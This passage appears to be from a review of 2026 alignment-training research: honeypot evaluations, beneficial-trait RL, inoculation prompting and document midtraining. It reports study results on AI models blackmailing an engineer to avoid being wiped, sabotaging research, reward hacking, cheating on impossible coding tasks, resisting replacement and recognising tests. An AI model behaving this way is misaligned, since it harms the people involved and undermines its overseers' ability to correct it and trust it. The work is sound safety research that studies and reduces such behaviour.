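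The finding predicts that the gain will fail on new questions, but Wu and colleagues had already predicted this without examining the network's internals. The layer-level account adds a way to check individual answers, but it doesn't explain why meaningless rewards strengthen recall. Clipping might be the reason, but putting weights back into a finished model cannot test that.

### From complete explanation to tools for safety

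The leading interpretability teams, which study how neural networks work internally, now focus less on explaining them completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that is more directly useful for safety.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand a network fully by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may become less able to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Developers also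 need to find out why models have misbehaved in incidents including cyberattacks on real systems.

Lindsey still includes basic research on how models generalise, and wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. A partial explanation may be enough for that. A monitor that reliably detects a toxic persona can be useful even if nobody knows why a particular dataset strengthened that persona, but choosing a training method in advance requires knowing more about the cause.

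Some researchers still think the larger goal is worth pursuing. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is making progress towards simpler and more faithful descriptions of how networks compute their outputs. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, aims to follow changes in the network as training makes them. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to detect each new structure as it appears, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate. Making the estimate would not require observing any failures, but the methods for doing so are still being developed.

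## Developers' reports on alignment training with advice, reasons and traits

Developers have to choose training data before anyone can explain what it will do inside the network. For alignment, they mostly try datasets and keep the ones that reduce misbehaviour. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that a small amount of training on conversations with users improved behaviour in situations that looked very different, and neither company can fully explain why.

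### Refusals that taught the model little

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from taking harmful actions when working as agents. The researchers used three honeypot evaluations. In one, the model handles a company's email and has been told to serve American interests. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which gives it a motive and an opportunity for blackmail. The other two offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three evaluations.

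Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes: the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might have had a gap. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so a model working as an agent may have relied on what it had learned about AIs in pre-training, including AIs in science fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

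To reduce misalignment, Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar scenarios, sampled responses, and kept about 10,000 in which the model had resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on these lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

The developers then changed how the model wrote the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before the conversation begins. They added the instruction during sampling and deleted it before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. In its responses, the model still turned down the same temptations, but it discussed ethics more.

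| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 22 |
| Correct refusals in similar scenarios | 30 | 15 |
| Correct refusals that also reason about ethics | about 30 | 3 |
| More of the same | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |
| Advice, without revising the prompts | – | 2 |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of responses | – | 19 |

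Some of these comparisons gave similar results when Kutasov and colleagues cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the drop from 15% to 3%. The "reasoning" in these datasets is the explanation a user would see. Sonnet 4's extended thinking, in which it works through a problem before answering, was off.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on scenarios that closely resemble the test may reduce only the misbehavior being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

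Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The model declines to pick a number, explains what the architect should investigate, and suggests who should take part in the decision. Claude produced the data in several steps:

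1. It drew principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should think and behave, and invented scenarios to test each one.
2. It wrote a prompt for each scenario, then revised the prompt to make it more realistic and less repetitive.
3. It answered the prompt under an instruction based on the constitution.
4. A new instance of Claude rewrote the answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution more closely.

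Sonnet 4 did as well with 3 million tokens of this data as with 85 million tokens of honeypot data, and it did better in a broader automated audit. Skipping the revision of the prompts raised the misalignment rate to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewriting raised it to 19%, almost as high as before training.

These results don't fit a general rule that on-policy data is best. The plain refusals were on-policy, but they worked much worse than responses written under special instructions or rewritten afterwards. One possible reason is that the filter checked only whether the model resisted the temptation. In mathematics, the correct answer is usually what training is meant to teach, but here two responses could reach the same decision and still differ in everything else the model might learn from them.

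However, Claude models also wrote the rewritten responses, so these may not have been very far from on-policy. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) suggest that closeness to on-policy matters. They fine-tuned two reasoning models on STAR-1, a safety dataset written with the help of DeepSeek-R1. A model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gained 0.39 on a safety scale from 0 to 1, while IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny gained only 0.02. Granite started with the higher score but finished with the lower one, so it still had room to improve. The STAR-1 text was also more predictable to the DeepSeek-based model. Kutasov and colleagues did not report how probable the rewritten responses were under Sonnet 4, so their results leave open the weaker rule that good training data should stay fairly close to what the model might write.

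### Whether the model learns reasons

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches the model why some actions are better than others. This would explain how conversations without tools could improve an agent's behaviour, and why adding ethical discussion to refusals helped so much even though the action stayed the same.

But both sides of the comparison included responses with reasons. In one sample written without any special instruction, the model refused to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". A sample written under the best instruction contains more ethical argument, but it also puts more weight on transparency and on following established rules. Either difference could have produced the gain.

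The final rewriting step has the same problem, because it could have improved the reasons, the general quality of the answer and its agreement with the constitution at once. The following experiments would help separate these explanations.

| Possible source of the gain | Experiment | Result if it is the main source |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical reasons | Keep each recommendation but replace the reasons with practical detail of equal length | Most of the gain disappears |
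| General quality | Rewrite the answers using a guide to good work with no ethical content | Most of the gain remains |
| Variety | Keep the number of tokens the same but use only a few kinds of dilemma | Most of the gain disappears |
| Resemblance to the constitution | Give equally careful reasons drawn from a different ethical code | Most of the gain disappears |

The existing ablations are evidence that variety alone doesn't explain the gains. The advice data without the final rewriting covered the same dilemmas as the full dataset but barely helped. Variety may still be necessary, since every version of the advice data was varied.

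The evidence on general quality is less direct. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected honeypot responses using Anthropic's ordinary preference model than when they selected them by whether the model had resisted the temptation. They attribute this to the preference model being a poor judge of such situations. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) includes a control much closer to the one in the table. The paper adapts Anthropic's method to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Its control is a second dataset generated from a handbook on "careful work" instead of the constitution. The project adopted Anthropic's method after training on examples of refused requests and successful jailbreaks had generalised poorly to new jailbreaks.

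Including explicit safety reasoning in the training data is not enough by itself to make a model reliably safer. Jia and colleagues compared three datasets that all contained long chains of such reasoning, and only STAR-1 brought consistent gains. After training on SafeChain, one of the other two, the model's safety score for explicit content fell from 0.52 to 0.49.

There may also be a simpler explanation, which is that Sonnet 4's own refusals contained little that was new to it, since it already resisted temptation in most runs. The rewritten responses were probably less likely under the model, so imitating them would have changed it more. Comparing datasets whose responses are equally probable under the model would test this. If their effects still differed as much, the content of the responses would have to be the cause.

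### Tools that the model never needed

In another Anthropic experiment, Kutasov and colleagues modified the conversations used in RL for harmlessness, which were mostly chats in which a user made a harmful request or tried a jailbreak. They kept the users' messages the same but added tool definitions, which were never useful for the task, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Mixing these conversations with the originals made the honeypot scores improve faster.

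This is consistent with a gap in the safety training. If the training included harmful requests only in plain chats, the model may have learned to be careful only there, and a list of tools may be enough to make a situation look different. The size of the effect is less clear, because the report's introduction says the change "substantially reduced" misalignment, while its results section describes the improvement as small but significant.

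The experiment also changed the tools and the system prompts together. Adding them separately would show which one matters. Irrelevant text of the same length as the tool definitions could serve as a placebo. If it worked equally well, the benefit would come from varied prompts in general, not from preparing the model to act as an agent.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanisms behind several of their findings, including those from separate experiments with documents and stories about AI. They write that this limits their ability to predict how the methods will behave in new settings.

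### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI's study used RL, so the model learned from its own samples throughout. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and willingness to accept correction. They had a language model write conversations to test these traits in 12 fields, from medicine to creative writing, and criteria for judging the answers. In one conversation, a user wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP tour in 50 minutes. The criteria reward an answer that avoids updating the whole fleet's software for the sake of appearances.

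The developers replaced 5% of a standard RL data mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with a baseline trained on standard data alone with the same compute. The tests came from many sources outside the project and covered deception, cheating on coding tasks, health advice and other areas.

| Comparison with the baseline | Tests improved | Significant gains | Significant losses | Average change (points) |
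|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 44 of 53 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 |
| Tests based on real user data only | 14 of 16 | – | – | +3.6 |
| Trained on health only, tested outside health | 17 of 19 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 |

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from the health-only model. Its score for avoiding cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400, even though its special training consisted only of health conversations. Transfer also occurred in the other direction, as a model whose special training excluded health and science still improved on health tests.

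Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Both models learned from their own fresh samples on the same prompts, so neither fresh sampling nor the choice of prompts can explain the difference. This comparison isolates the effect of the reward more cleanly than anything in Anthropic's report.

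The two rewards may have differed in more than ethical content, however. The beneficial-trait reward used criteria written for each conversation, while the control used a generic standard. A control with equally detailed criteria about, say, clarity and technical accuracy would show whether specific feedback accounts for some of the gain. Rewarding only the recommendation in one run and only the explanation in another would test Anthropic's idea about reasons.

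### Refusals, test artefacts and general ability

A model can look safer by refusing more often. The new training raised the refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. To check whether this explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on questions that neither had refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

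That average includes seven tests of the traits that the training rewarded. The average gain on the other 13 is 0.061. On some of the most safety-relevant tests, almost no gain remains. The score for not scheming rose from 0.549 to 0.551, and the score for honest reasoning fell from 0.613 to 0.610. Leaving out refused questions may also leave out the ones where the training mattered most, so these figures don't prove that refusals caused the gains on those tests. But they make the improvement in deception look less certain than the headline result does. The improvement in cheating on coding tasks, however, remained large, and the trained model refused those tasks less often.

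Jagadeesh and colleagues also considered whether the model had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. The gains on the 16 tests based on real user data are some evidence against this. Those gains average 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37 tests. The gap may arise because the tests cover different behaviours, but we would also expect it if part of the gain came from recognising tests.

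The trained model's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and from 23.4% to 30.5% on the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, gains that are hard to explain as better values. Jagadeesh and colleagues present them as evidence that alignment training did not harm the model's abilities. The gains could also mean that the training encouraged a general habit, such as checking one's work, which would help with coding and with many alignment tests. Running the same benchmarks on the model trained for general helpfulness would show whether the gains depend on the beneficial-trait reward. The study's error bars come from sampling test questions, so they don't measure how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

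Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that the tests share a few underlying traits, perhaps belonging to a persona that the training strengthens. Their evidence, from 13 existing OpenAI models, is modest. The average correlation between pairs of the 33 alignment tests was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce, but a model's score on one test is still only a weak guide to its score on another. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a toxic persona inside GPT-4o, which makes the idea more plausible, though nobody has shown that beneficial-trait training works through a similar feature.

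### Resistance to harmful steering

The trained model was also harder to push towards bad behaviour. When a prompt told it to act as a careless medical adviser, its average score on five health tests fell by 0.119, compared with 0.251 for the baseline model. A prompt encouraging careful advice helped both models about equally, so the trained model had not just become less responsive to instructions.

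Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the beneficial-trait model's score fell by 0.08 and the comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had not gone through RL, and a long period of ordinary RL might make any model's behaviour harder to change, whatever the reward. They say that further work is needed to isolate the sources of the greater resistance. They do not report the simple experiment of giving the same harmful fine-tuning to the baseline that had equal compute.

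### Asking for the behaviour that training should not teach

Both companies got better behaviour by adding good examples or rewards. Inoculation prompting, which two groups developed independently in 2025, instead keeps the bad examples and changes the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour. When developers later use the model without that request, it shows the behaviour less than it would have after ordinary training.

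In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to use both Spanish and capitals. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. When the training prompts included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere.

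Tan and colleagues attribute this to how surprising the training data is. A model trained without the prompt can fit Spanish answers only by becoming a model that speaks Spanish. The prompt makes Spanish the expected response, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

Tan and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. First, they tried a placebo prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention faulty code, and it did not reduce misalignment. Second, they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then used those sentences as inoculation prompts while training the model on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, although it would have had no connection to Spanish before the first stage. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect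 than a direct request for capitals, and they don't know why.

### Predicting how well a prompt will work

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, turned a similar idea into a formula. Let T be how often a model shows a trait, such as cheating on coding tests. Then

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,\big(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}}\big)$$

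The left side is the change in the trait when the model has no special prompt. T_data is how often the training data shows the trait, and T_prompted is how often the untrained model shows it when the inoculation prompt asks for it. The factor k measures how much a change learned with the prompt carries over when the prompt is removed.

Suppose 90% of the training answers cheat, and the untrained model cheats 5% of the time normally and 70% of the time when a prompt asks it to. If k is 1, training with that prompt raises the model's normal cheating rate by 20 points, to 25%, whereas ordinary training would raise it to 90%. If the prompt already made the untrained model cheat 90% of the time, training with it would leave the normal rate at 5%.

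The formula is useful only if k is fairly stable. In 32 measurements with GPT-4.1 mini, covering eight traits, k was usually close to 1. The formula can also predict a failure. When the training data was both empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness stopped the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness, because playful responses tend to be empathetic and the prompt had already produced both traits.

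Anthropic's honeypot experiments provide the reverse case. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on well-behaved responses lowered misalignment more when each response followed an instruction telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This fits the formula, because the instruction raises the starting rate of misbehaviour, so the rate has further to fall.

Wichers and colleagues also tested whether prompts that draw out more of the unwanted behaviour make better inoculations. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. These figures include neutral and unrelated prompts, such as "Do not write any code in C#", which neither drew out the behaviour nor prevented it from spreading, so they are less useful for choosing between two plausible prompts. For sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond"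 made it much less effective.

The result hardest to reconcile with the formula came from Qwen 2 7B, a model without instruction training. None of the inoculation prompts made the model cheat before this training, so the formula predicts no benefit from any of them, but they still reduced cheating. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculation prompts often fail to draw out the unwanted trait before training, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests.

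A finer measure might resolve this. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a prompt's effect by how much more likely it makes the training response y:

$$A(x,y) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x,\text{prompt}) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x,\text{no prompt})$$

where π₀ is the untrained model. A prompt that raised the probability of a cheating answer from one in a million to one in a thousand would have a score of 6.9, yet a few hundred samples would probably contain no cheating. The larger A is, the less the model has to change to fit the response. Measuring A for the Qwen 2 prompts would show whether the explanation survives its clearest counterexample.

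### When the behaviour comes back

The formula assumes that the model fully learns the unwanted behaviour when the inoculation prompt is present, so we should expect the behaviour to return with that prompt. More worryingly, other prompts can also bring it back.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The trained model behaved well on the usual test questions but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That system prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another experiment, the training data included answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost never identified themselves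 as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. The system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect.

A prompt with the opposite meaning should not make the bad behaviour more expected, so these models seem to have linked the behaviour to the prompt's wording or form as well as its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented word that marked the unsafe setting. Mentioning quarantine in the prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of questions, and prompts that negated the inoculation often still triggered it.

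The problem also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, when a prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code. A model can therefore do well on standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contains cues from its training.

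On-policy data reduced this effect in one model. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set of answers with the same request in the prompt. They discarded every response containing a word that began with "a" so that GPT-4.1 would have something to learn from its own answers. With the exact training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. With similar or opposite prompts, the model trained on its own responses showed no misalignment.

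On-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but Qwen3-32B did not show the same benefit. Dubiński and colleagues varied how far the training data was from each model's own responses and found that conditional misalignment rose as the text became less likely under the model. Tan and colleagues' explanation predicts this result, which suggests that on-policy data helps here because it is unsurprising, not because it is fresh. Training on another model's answers, chosen to be as likely under the student model as its own, would test this directly.

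## Conflicting results from training on documents about aligned AI

Developers can also try to shape a model's behaviour before it learns to hold a conversation. In document training, they train it on synthetic articles and stories about how an AI behaves, written to resemble its pre-training data. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several smaller groups tested versions of this. Some reported large improvements, while others found little effect outside tests that resembled the documents.

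Kutasov and colleagues believe that when a model's safety training has a gap, the model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pre-training. If so, documents that improve its expectations of AIs should help even in situations that nobody thought to include in post-training.

### How document training works

The method usually has four steps:

1. Developers write a description of the behaviour they want, such as a constitution or a list of traits.
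2. A language model turns it into documents. At Anthropic, Claude lists about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divides them into several thousand subtypes, and drafts several documents for each. A new instance of Claude rewrites every draft, and a final check removes those that conflict with the constitution. Some of the documents are neutral or critical about the constitution, as real articles would be.
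3. Developers train the pre-trained model to predict the text of these documents, often mixed with ordinary pre-training text to protect its general abilities.
4. They continue with post-training as usual.

Because this stage falls between pre-training and post-training, many researchers call it alignment midtraining.

### Fewer misaligned choices in small models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They wrote 4,174 questions that each offer an AI a good and a bad option. In one, the AI can make its successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, they generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, some choosing well and others badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

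The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last column gives results after identical SFT and DPO.

| Pre-training text | Questions with matching documents, % | Other questions, % | Matching questions after post-training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Web text and documents about misaligned AIs | 51 | 40 | 27 |
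| Web text and documents about aligned AIs | 9 | 6 | 13 |

Adding documents about aligned AIs helped much more than removing discussion of AI, and most of the benefit survived post-training. Adding them only at the very end of pre-training worked nearly as well, with a rate of 15% after post-training.

The third row is harder to explain. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it did better than the model trained without them. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only late in training, the rate after post-training was about 45%, worse than with ordinary web text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

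The models were too small to work as agents, so every test was multiple choice. The post-training included no RL, and pre-training was too expensive to repeat.

### Less blackmail from Claude

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training on documents could change what an agent does. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then fine-tuned it on generic conversations. The model's blackmail rate in the honeypot evaluation fell from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling when the document set reached about 350 million tokens.

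Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in an ordinary but difficult conversation, and narrated its reasons. None were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut misalignment rates by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. But in experiments by Tice and colleagues, fiction about virtuous AIs did much less than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Tice and colleagues suggest that too many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, or that their small models could not generalise from everyday settings to dangerous ones. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether it matters that their stories emphasise psychological health, or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

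They also rewrote the documents as conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations, though their advantage on open-ended questions was slight. This may be because a model already learns facts from documents during pre-training, whereas unfamiliar claims in conversations may teach it that the assistant makes things up. The comparison measured the models' answers about the constitution, so it doesn't show whether documents are also better at preventing blackmail.

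To see whether the effect would last, the researchers ran RL on four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout. But the RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents did. The result doesn't show whether the advantage would last if RL rewarded only correct answers or working code.

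### The same examples, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, propose that documents change what a model learns from later examples. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a taste in cheese by a preference for affordable things, and another on documents that explained the same taste by a preference for American things. Both copies then learned from identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

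The conversations alone could not have produced this difference, because both copies were trained on the same ones. On this account, the model learns what to do from the examples, and the documents determine which of several possible reasons it learns for doing it.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agents that discover they are about to be replaced. Their documents explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The later training consisted of short conversations that followed the same principles.

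| Model | No alignment training, % misaligned | Conversations with written reasoning, % | Documents, then conversations, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The documents contained only 41 million tokens, and their advantage shrank when the researchers used many more conversations. For Qwen3-32B, training on enough conversations with reasoning brought misalignment close to zero without any documents, so the documents may add less in a pipeline with a lot of later reasoning training.

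### A test with more realistic tasks

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the documents made by Tice and colleagues on a reasoning model about the size of o4-mini. One run used 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AIs, another used the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide the documents' effects.

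On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on aligned documents first and the one trained on misaligned documents last. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models did much better than the small models had.

In seven chat-based tests, the two sets of documents mostly had similar effects. The aligned documents led to better behaviour in a blackmail scenario, but the misaligned ones led to higher scores on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both models did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. In agent tasks, which offered chances to break rules secretly or to cheat on impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

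The researchers could not explain why documents about misbehaving AIs sometimes produced the better-aligned model. They guess that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour more efficiently during RL. This fits the chat results, where most scores improved during RL even without safety training. But it does not explain the multiple-choice results, where the two sets of documents had opposite effects. The researchers also mention that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests.

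Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a mixed result from a third company. Training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's traits improved its behaviour on most of four unfamiliar safety tests, and often added to the benefit of later training on conversations that showed the same traits. But these improvements came after many weeks of failed attempts, several of which badly damaged the model's abilities. In the early attempts, the model could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them.

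### Differences that could explain the conflict

| Study | What the documents describe | Tokens of documents | Later training | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing well or badly in situations like those in the test | 5.5 billion, or 0.5 billion when added late | SFT and DPO, including safety data | Multiple choice |
| OpenAI | The same | 340 million | SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, with no safety training | Multiple choice, chat and agent tasks |
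| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs | Up to about 350 million | Generic conversations, followed in some runs by RL for harmlessness | Blackmail and other honeypots |
| Li and colleagues | Principles about self-preservation and pursuing goals | 41 million | Conversations that follow the same principles | Agents facing replacement |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing a list of traits | Not reported | Conversations that show the same traits | Chat and agent tasks under pressure |

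The number of tokens is unlikely to be the main reason for the conflict. OpenAI used about as many as Anthropic did and far more than Li and colleagues, although the documents were different.

The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. OpenAI found an effect in the same direction as Tice and colleagues when it used the same multiple-choice questions. It also found that documents about aligned AI helped in a blackmail scenario, the test Anthropic emphasises. The conflict is mainly about how far the benefit spreads beyond such cases, which the favourable studies tested less widely. For example, the principles that Li and colleagues taught dealt directly with the fear of replacement that their test was designed to provoke.

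Differences in later training are another plausible reason for the conflict. In the favourable studies, later training included at least some examples of good behaviour or rewards for it, whereas OpenAI deliberately left these out. If the documents mainly help a model interpret such examples, they would have had little effect in OpenAI's pipeline.

The documents' content could also help explain the conflicting results. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used documents about the assistant they were training, while OpenAI's test used documents about fictional AIs with other names. Anthropic's documents also covered a whole character instead of one choice at a time. But Anthropic's stories about other AIs helped too, so the name alone can't explain the difference.

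The OpenAI pipeline differed from the original study by Tice and colleagues in the model, the amount of text and the later training. No experiment has changed only one of these features in the OpenAI pipeline.

### Changing one ingredient in an invented world

The closest thing to such an experiment appeared in September. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer.

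On new cases where the rules disagreed, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on the other documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This supports the idea that documents can decide what a model learns from ambiguous examples. The researchers then varied the set-up:

- **Conflicting examples:** When they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time.
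- **Amount of text:** Increasing the documents many times over changed behaviour less than changing a small share of the examples did.
- **Rules missing from the examples:** The later examples left out two of the charter's seven rules. When trained on examples that always followed the charter, the largest model obeyed these two rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone applying them.
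- **Type of later training:** In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when SFT came next, but by only 8 points when RL without written reasoning did.

The last result makes later training a more convincing explanation for the weak effects in the OpenAI test. But the tasks were artificial, and most settings had only one run. Baines and colleagues also copied public methods, and they expect the leading companies to have better ones.

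The 164 conflicting examples barely changed what the charter model said in conversation. It still knew the charter and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit, but it usually chose the cheapest crew. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the reversal in its choices.

Documents may offer little protection against harmful later training in general. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs*, a 2026 study of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, used 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (gaming the reward instead of doing the task) as compatible with being aligned. These documents also failed to stop the misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

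### Repeating the favourable experiments

Baines and colleagues also repeated the experiments by Li and colleagues and reproduced the agent result. In their own training runs with Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment was 6% with documents and 44% without. When 2% of the later examples went against the principles, the documents still helped, but misalignment rose to 31% with them and 65% without.

The cheese result was less consistent. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American by themselves, without affecting what it learns from the cheese conversations. To separate these effects, the researchers calculated

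$$\Delta = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{conversations}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

where T is how strongly the model shows the value after each kind of training. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind, 45% with the conversations and 50% with the documents. If it reaches 55% with both, the two effects have simply added up and Δ is zero. If it reaches 70%, Δ is 15 points, which suggests that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations.

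Across six models and two values, Δ was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, Δ was 16 points for American values and −4 for affordability, though the −4 was within the margin of error. The researchers did not have all the original data or scoring code, which may account for some of the difference.

Results can also vary unpredictably with model size. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked setting. This worked for a 120-billion-parameter model, but not reliably for the 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family. The researchers suspect the method is sensitive to training settings.

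### What a mechanism would have to predict

These studies suggest at least three explanations for how training on these documents might work. Each predicts a different outcome for the OpenAI test, and none easily explains all the results.

| Possible mechanism | Prediction for the OpenAI test | Result that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Documents change how the model expects AIs to behave | Misaligned documents make behaviour worse | Misaligned documents improved some chat scores |
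| Documents make alignment more salient | Both kinds of documents help about equally | The two kinds had opposite effects on multiple-choice questions |
| Documents settle what later examples mean | Little effect, because there were no later examples of good values | Claude blackmailed less after documents and generic conversations |

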